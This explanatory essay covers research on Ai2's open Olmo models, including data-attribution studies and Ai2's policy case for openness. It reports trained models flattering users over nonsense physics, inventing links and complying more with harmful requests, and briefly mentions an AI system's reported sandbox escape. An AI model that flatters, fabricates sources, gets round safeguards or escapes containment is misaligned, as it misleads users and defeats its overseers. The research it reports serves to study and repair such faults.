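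Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the training reduced harmful responses by 63 percent. Keeping those pairs but swapping their labels, so that the answer marked worse became the preferred one, reduced them by 78 percent, which suggests that many pairs were mislabelled. Ranking the full dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on influence estimates and $500 for having a language model read the pairs. The study needed both the preference pairs and the checkpoints from before and after preference training.

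In June 2026 Goodfire went further and tried to predict the effects of preference data before training on it. *Predictive Data Debugging* summarises the work, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) gives the details. The researchers used Dolci, Ai2's post-training data for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 preference pairs. They ran the answers through a model and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a refusal or a religious topic. They then grouped related features and sorted the pairs by subject. For each subject, they measured how much more often a group of features appeared in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They compared the result with the rest of the dataset because preferred answers tend to be longer, so almost any feature may appear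 more often in them.

If refusals on one subject are much more common among the rejected answers, the method predicts that training will make the model refuse less often on that subject. Bhalla and colleagues ran the training and compared the predicted changes with the real ones. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the real changes (an R² of 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, did less well, with an R² of 0.58.

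The method predicted that preference training would weaken a safeguard, and tests confirmed that the trained models were more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers traced this to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one declined. They also found problems that nobody would have thought to test for. The trained models praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics and, on sensitive topics, offered links that were almost always made up. They also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die.

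To repair the safeguard, Bhalla and colleagues compared several methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, two of them Olmo models. The most reliable was reward shaping, which changes the reward that training tries to increase:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

Here r is the original reward for answer y to prompt x, s measures how strongly the answer expresses an unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction removes the part of the reward that came from expressing that concept. Reversing the sign strengthens a concept instead, such as refusing harmful requests. Only reward shaping fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. The models kept much of the general improvement from preference training.

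As a further check, the researchers deliberately introduced a fault by rewriting 5 percent of the training data to mention goblins. This led a model to bring up goblins in about half its answers, and the researchers' corrections greatly reduced this. They had less success with the narrow problems in the real data. They tried to correct four, including the physics flattery and the fan fiction, but reliably reduced only the made-up links, and those only partly.

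Bhalla and colleagues could not have done this work without the individual preference pairs, but the rest of Olmo mattered less. They measured both R² figures on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B after training it on Ai2's data, so open post-training data and another developer's open weights were enough for this result.

Sun, Conmy and Engels reached a similar result on Olmo itself in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference training. They predicted the changes in values from the preference data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean they ranked the changes perfectly).

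### Tracing social reasoning

Attribution is much harder for pretraining data, which is far larger than preference data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Georgia Tech, tried pretraining attribution on Olmo 3 7B in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*. They wanted to know whether reasoning about people draws on different text from reasoning about science. They sorted web pages and PDFs from Olmo's pretraining data by 24 topics and 24 formats (576 categories) and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, a total of 5.68 million.

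The team calculated a gradient for each document and for the questions in four benchmarks. A gradient is the direction in which training on a piece of text would push the model's weights. A document's influence score is positive if its gradient points in a similar direction to a question's, and negative if it points the opposite way. Scores for single documents are unreliable, so the team averaged them within each category. The whole project took about 37,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips.

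The pattern of scores across the 576 categories for SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with the pattern for any other benchmark, while the other three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Text about literature and social life and text from question-and-answer forums helped performance on SocialIQA, while technical documentation was most important for the other three. Oddly, the highest-scoring category for SocialIQA was customer support pages about literature, which are mostly short and full of dialogue.

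A high score does not prove that the documents matter, so the team also made the model "unlearn" some of them through further training designed to undo their effect. They compared unlearning the most influential documents on a topic with unlearning random documents on the same topic. The table's figures come from the project's web page, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues' *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026).

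| Benchmark | Influence of literature customer support pages (standard deviations from average) | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning influential documents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | +16.00 | 1.60 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −1.92 | −0.26 |
| MMLU social sciences (knowledge) | −7.31 | 0.17 |
| MMLU science and technology (knowledge) | −5.75 | 0.20 |

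The check worked for SocialIQA, although the effect was small. The two knowledge results are too close to zero to be strong evidence, and on ARC-Challenge unlearning random documents did slightly more damage. The scores therefore seem to identify useful text for one of the four benchmarks. This analysis required the pretraining data, and Matlin and colleagues note that models released without it are unsuitable for this kind of attribution, even if their weights are open.

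### When removing the examples changes nothing

The strongest evidence against attribution methods also comes from Olmo. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Alignment Forum, 2026), Rosser and Lee chose seven behaviours of Olmo 3 7B, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several attribution methods to find the supervised training examples that seemed responsible, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

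Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid". Yet removing the 10 percent of examples with the highest scores did not change how often the model used the phrase. Stripping bold formatting from all the training examples did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. This is direct evidence that training text can match a model's output without causing it.

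The methods themselves had some use. Training a model on risky financial advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then used each method to pick 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing examples | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
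| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The best methods succeed when a behaviour comes from one identifiable source. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the behaviours they studied in Olmo have no such source. Mid-training already includes many assistant-style conversations, so later training on almost anything may bring out the whole assistant character, including its bold text and balanced arguments. Models they trained only on coding problems still presented both sides of political questions, which supports this idea. It would also explain why Goodfire struggled with the fan fiction. Bhalla and colleagues filtered such stories out of the preference data, but training still increased the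 behaviour. They then found a much larger cluster of these stories in the data from an earlier stage.

Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the methods picked out did reduce it. This fits Goodfire's success in repairing the weakened safeguard. Rosser and Lee used only about 25,000 examples and a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights, so full-scale training might give different results. Their experiment also needed more of Ai2's material than Goodfire's did, because they had to start from the checkpoint saved after mid-training. For now, predicting what a dataset will teach a model looks much easier than removing a lesson afterwards. The Georgia Tech map should also be treated with caution, because it relies on a method related to gradient-based influence, which did poorly in the planted test.

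### Do the findings apply to frontier models?

All these experiments used models with at most 70 billion weights, and most used 7 or 8 billion. Companies train their most capable models on far more text. Spiesberger and colleagues note that some runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens, about five times as many as Olmo 3's pretraining used. They expect datasets this large to contain more paraphrased benchmark questions, partly because companies now deliberately generate rewritten text, but nobody outside those companies can count the questions.

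Some findings hold as models grow. The weakened safeguard that Goodfire found in Olmo 2 was worse in the 32-billion-weight model than in the 7-billion one, and reward shaping worked on a 70-billion-weight Llama. Other findings reverse, so testing only small models can lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, small models did worse on stories about false beliefs than on stories about true ones, while larger models showed the opposite pattern.

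The methods are more likely to carry over to other models than the findings. A company with different preference data has no reason to expect the same fan fiction, but it can run Goodfire's analysis on its data before training. Matlin and colleagues are repeating their study on two other 7-billion-weight models with public training data, Comma and DCLM. The results will show whether their map depends on Olmo's data, but not whether it changes with model size.

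### Which studies Ai2 publicises

Ai2's website accounts of the Goodfire and Georgia Tech studies are both more favourable than the research itself. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire predicted changes in behaviour using "Olmo's open training pipeline", but does not mention that the main prediction was tested on Llama or that most of the narrow problems resisted correction. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes the unlearning test on SocialIQA but omits the three benchmarks where the test gave weak or contrary results. Anyone judging the value of openness from these accounts would overestimate how well attribution works.

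Papers by Spiesberger and colleagues and by Rosser and Lee also used the same public releases to show errors in Ai2's data and the limits of a method that Ai2 promotes. Spiesberger and colleagues thank the Olmo team for "responding with grace to criticism". They also warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because they could find the problem only in a model whose developer had released the data.

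## What does Ai2 argue in AI policy, and what do critics answer?

Ai2's leaders have taken part in public debate about AI since the institute opened. Oren Etzioni mostly argued that fears of superintelligent machines were premature. Ali Farhadi argued that AI should be open, and Ai2 has continued to make that case since he left. Under both men, Ai2 argued that governments should not restrict AI research itself.

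### Etzioni on superintelligence and regulation

In late 2014, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were warning that AI could endanger humanity. Etzioni replied in an essay that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", according to excerpts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He thought an AI system was no more likely to pursue its own purposes than a calculator was to make its own calculations. In a public lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), Etzioni gave the example of AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go but could not decide to play anything else. He also pointed out that computer viruses have no intelligence and are dangerous because they spread on their own.

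In March 2016, Etzioni surveyed fellows of the main American association of AI researchers. He asked only when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

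In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that Etzioni had not asked about threats at all in his survey. Bostrom had asked about them in his own survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and he was worried. He and Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he defended his survey as unique data.

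Etzioni's survey provided useful data about timing, but Dafoe and Russell were right that it could not settle whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The timing also looks different now, since the second of the survey's periods, which only six people chose, began in 2026.

Etzioni's own lecture illustrates well the risk that worried Dafoe and Russell. He imagined telling a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive, and the assistant deleting a dataset that had taken years to assemble. The assistant does harm because the instruction left out something its owner took for granted, not because it has malice or goals of its own. Etzioni blamed a lack of common sense, which better AI might supply. Dafoe and Russell thought greater intelligence would make the problem worse, because people would find it harder to predict or undo what the system did.

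Etzioni did want some regulation. In a September 2017 article for the New York Times, which also appeared as The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he proposed three rules:

- An AI system must obey every law that applies to its human operator, so "My A.I. did it" is no excuse.
- It must disclose that it is not human.
- It must not keep or reveal confidential information without the source's explicit approval.

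He also wanted every system to have an off switch. But he thought governments should regulate applications, such as cars and toys, rather than AI research. He argued that the field was too ill-defined to regulate, and that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it.

Oren Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, took the same position in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (2017). They supported a pause in building autonomous weapons and proposed "AI Guardians", programs that would keep other AI systems within set limits. They admitted that nobody knows how to build a perfect guardian. A response in Issues in Science and Technology's *Eyes on AI* agreed that existential risk did not justify regulating all AI development, but objected that the article gave a false impression that AI would need very little regulation.

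Etzioni's view of the danger from AI has changed little. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a timescale of 50 to 100 years. In 2020 he named some warning signs that would show human-level AI was close, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that pass limited tests of common sense, according to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2023, when two open letters warned of catastrophe, he told a reporter that "hypothetical" was a polite word for talk of existential risk, according to the Oman Observer.

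By October 2026 Etzioni was giving more attention to controls. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who has long warned about AI risk. They agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need. They disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's escape from its sandbox (an isolated test environment) that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error. Limiting access fits Etzioni's original argument well, because if autonomy is what makes software dangerous, AI agents that work for hours without supervision deserve more concern than AlphaGo did.

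### Can people trust a model they cannot examine?

Etzioni and his father also worried that AI was becoming a black box. They cited Jenna Burrell, a Berkeley researcher, who says outsiders may not understand a system because its owner keeps it secret, because they lack the technical knowledge, or because it is too complex even for its programmers. Publishing a model removes the secrecy and lets more specialists work on the complexity.

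Ai2's core argument for openness is that researchers need it to evaluate AI models scientifically. "Without actual openness, it's hard to be scientific about the evaluation," Farhadi said in Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024). In its July 2026 statement, Ai2 argued that trust should come from independent researchers examining the evidence, not from a developer's assurances. It called a fully open model "essential" to all its examples, which included studies of demographic bias in clinical uses of AI and of how models reason about drug names.

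A company could instead give selected auditors confidential access to its data and checkpoints. The auditors could then examine the models that most people use, whereas Ai2's openness only lets outsiders examine Ai2's models.

But with controlled access, the company would decide who gets in, what they may examine and perhaps what they may publish. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't need permission to search Olmo's training data, and anyone who doubts their findings can repeat the search. Controlled access is better for checking a particular commercial product, while researchers can better develop auditing methods on open models. Governments could support both, since neither requires companies to publish everything.

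### Does openness prevent control by a few companies?

Farhadi told the Associated Press in February 2025 that "the biggest threat to AI innovation is the closed nature of the practice". He compared open AI with open-source software, which anyone can read, change and build on. He called Meta's models "great" but said they were not open source because Meta had not released every part. When OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, Hajishirzi similarly called for "deeper, more verifiable standards of openness" in GeekWire's *Open-weight debate*.

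The comparison with software is imperfect. A programmer can read source code, find a mistake and fix it cheaply, but nobody can read a model's weights this way, and changing an early step in training may mean paying millions of dollars to train the model again. Lambert conceded in Interconnects' *Why I build open language models* that control "is not democratized because few organizations have the resources" to take part, although everyone can see the builders' decisions.

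Most of the practical benefits also require only open weights. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers gains little from trillions of tokens of training text. Ai2 itself says that open-weight models give organisations more choice and make them less dependent on any single provider. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) likewise found that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software. Many people do not want even open weights. Introducing an interview with Lambert, Turing Post mentioned the "very practical reasons" that most people still rely on closed models, even if they support openness in principle.

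The best reply is that a company that releases weights can stop doing so. GeekWire reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had signalled a possible move away from open releases, citing possible safety concerns. If a developer has published only weights, outsiders can keep using the old model but will struggle to build its successor. With a full recipe, another group can continue the work, and Google's engineers have shown that Ai2's recipe for the first two training stages works elsewhere. This protects only models that another group can afford to train, and it does little to reduce the largest companies' lead.

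### What has Ai2 asked the US government to do?

In March 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Ai2 (2025) recommended that the government fund an open ecosystem in which several kinds of institution would share models, data and code. It also recommended avoiding "burdensome requirements on open-source AI", arguing that over-regulation would cause breakthroughs to happen overseas, "without American input, values, or oversight". Etzioni had made much the same argument about China in 2017.

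The office received more than 10,000 comments, and many companies and research bodies also praised open-source AI, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). The plan, published that July, encouraged open models, left developers free to decide whether to release their own, and promised to improve researchers' access to computing. This was close to what Ai2 wanted, but with so many similar comments, we can't tell how much Ai2 contributed. Lambert, who co-wrote Ai2's comment, described the passages on open models as "limited" in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. The plan also grouped open-source and open-weight models together, so it did not adopt the distinction that matters most to Ai2.

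The OMAI award followed in August and closely matches Ai2's first recommendation. But a federal project of that size usually takes much longer than five months to plan and review, so the recommendation probably did not cause the award.

In its July 2026 statement, Ai2 asked for continued access to open AI materials and "viable pathways" for smaller institutions to build advanced systems. It warned that American researchers increasingly rely on open models from abroad and argued that the United States needs models its own institutions can inspect, adapt and run. Ai2 named no bill or regulation in the statement, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

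The argument that openness helps the United States compete is hard to reconcile with releasing everything to everyone, including foreign competitors. Early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with a cheap and capable model, Farhadi told GeekWire that openness was the only way for the United States to "maintain its edge". He also celebrated DeepSeek's success as proof that "open source will win". GeekWire described parts of DeepSeek's approach, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as following Ai2's earlier work. If so, Ai2's openness helped a Chinese competitor as well as American companies.

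Farhadi answered that no country can move as fast alone, however much it spends. Ai2 has gained from the exchange between countries, since Olmo 3 learned much of its reasoning from the output of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. Although this is a good argument for open science, it is a weak argument that openness gives one country a lead, because every other country can use the same results. The argument that openness gives a country independence is stronger, because an American university that has Olmo's weights, data and code can keep using them whatever a foreign company or government decides, even though Chinese models helped to produce them.

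### Is openness the safer course?

In his statement for the US Senate's AI forums of late 2023 (*Ali Farhadi statement*), Farhadi wrote that "closed and safe are not synonyms". He later told Axios that open AI would be safer in the long run because more people could work on its problems. According to Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI*, outsiders find ways around a closed model's safeguards and report them, and the company then makes undocumented repairs. Ai2 says these repairs are "like band-aids" because each covers one narrow behaviour.

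A company can apply a stopgap fix to every copy of a closed model at once, see what people ask it, and block those who misuse it. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that nobody can recall open weights after release, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that people can run the models where nobody is monitoring them. It also recognises that open weights benefit research and people with few resources.

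A malicious user of Olmo does not even need to remove the safeguards, because Ai2 publishes the base model and the checkpoints from before post-training, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If Ai2 later finds a fault and releases a safer version, the old one stays in circulation.

Lambert answers that much oversight of AI does not depend on how a developer releases a model. Laws against fraud, for instance, apply whether someone uses an open or a closed model, much as Etzioni's first rule would require. Lambert is also sceptical of the "experts" who predicted that open models would spread risks such as disinformation. But legal responsibility may not deter a determined attacker, and a lack of disasters with weaker models is limited evidence about stronger ones.

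### Small models and frontier models

The danger of a release depends on what it adds to the tools people already have. Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a submission to the US Commerce Department, calls this added danger marginal risk and measures it against closed models and older technologies such as search engines. Olmo 3 adds very little by this test, because anyone who wants help with a dangerous scientific task can already download Qwen 3 32B, which does better than Olmo on science questions.

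The same marginal-risk test gives a very different result at the frontier. If a model is the first to give useful help with building a biological weapon, for example, releasing its weights makes all of that help permanently available. The test can also miss danger that builds up over many releases. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, every release looks acceptable, but after ten of them the total danger may have grown a great deal. To prevent this, a government needs a fixed limit on dangerous abilities as well as a comparison with the previous model.

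Some critics have asked for such a limit. Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of "high-risk" models from becoming widely available. No plausible version of that rule would cover today's Olmo models, so Ai2 could accept it without changing its releases. But Ai2's March 2025 recommendations opposed burdensome rules on open-source AI, with no exception for the most capable models. Ai2 may fear that a rule for large companies would eventually reach small laboratories, which have fewer lawyers and less money for compliance. That would be a reason to set the threshold carefully, but not to oppose having one.

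Ai2 also cannot rely forever on weak models to keep its releases safe. The models it is building for the OMAI project are supposed to predict what proteins do. This knowledge could help someone design a medicine or a toxin, so Ai2 will have a stronger reason to test for dangerous abilities before each release.

### What Ai2 does about misuse

Ai2 once relied partly on licences to restrict how people used its releases. Farhadi told the Senate that it released models and data, when possible, under its ImpACT licence, which restricts certain uses and sets each party's rights and duties after a risk assessment. Ai2 first released Dolma under this licence, but in April 2024 switched it to one that mainly requires users to credit the source. It releases Olmo models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict their use. Restrictions would have given Ai2 grounds to sue a company that broke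 them, but would have done little to stop a criminal. They also made it harder to call the releases open source, since the usual definition does not allow limits on use.

Ai2 now puts more effort into safety training and tools. According to its *Research principles*, Ai2 publishes safety data, tests for detecting risks, and safeguards that other developers can add to their models. One such safeguard, WildGuard, flags harmful requests and answers. Ai2 also studies how to make models unlearn harmful behaviour. This work helps developers who want a safe product, and it reduces accidental harm to ordinary users. It cannot stop someone who has the weights from deliberately misusing them, and it sometimes fails even without an attacker, as when preference training weakened Olmo's refusals.

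### Copyright and privacy in the training data

Farhadi told the Associated Press that other companies may hide their training data because some of it contains "questionable material" or because they regard it as their most valuable property. Publishing the data also adds a legal risk. A company that trains on a copyrighted article makes copies for its own use, while Ai2 gives copies to everyone who downloads the dataset. A court might accept the training as fair use, the exception in American law that permits some unlicensed copying, but not the distribution.

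Ai2's nonprofit status is only a partial defence against copyright objections. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office took a more favourable view of noncommercial research than of commercial products that compete with the original works. But Ai2's licences allow commercial use, so a company can train a product on a collection that Ai2 assembled for research, without asking or paying the writers.

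When developers publish their training data, writers can discover that their work was used. That happened with Books3, a collection of about 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. Because it was public, authors could search it for their own titles, and a Danish anti-piracy group had it taken offline in 2023. Developers who keep their data secret are much less likely to face copyright complaints, so the law may give them an advantage over more transparent developers who copied the same text.

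The privacy risk depends largely on where the text came from. Anyone could already download the web pages in Common Crawl, so Ai2 adds little exposure by publishing a filtered version. The academic PDFs pose more risk because Ai2 collected them itself, and no filter catches all the personal information in so large a collection. If someone complains about a bank statement in the dataset, Ai2 can delete it from its own copy but, as with the weights, not from copies that other people have already downloaded.
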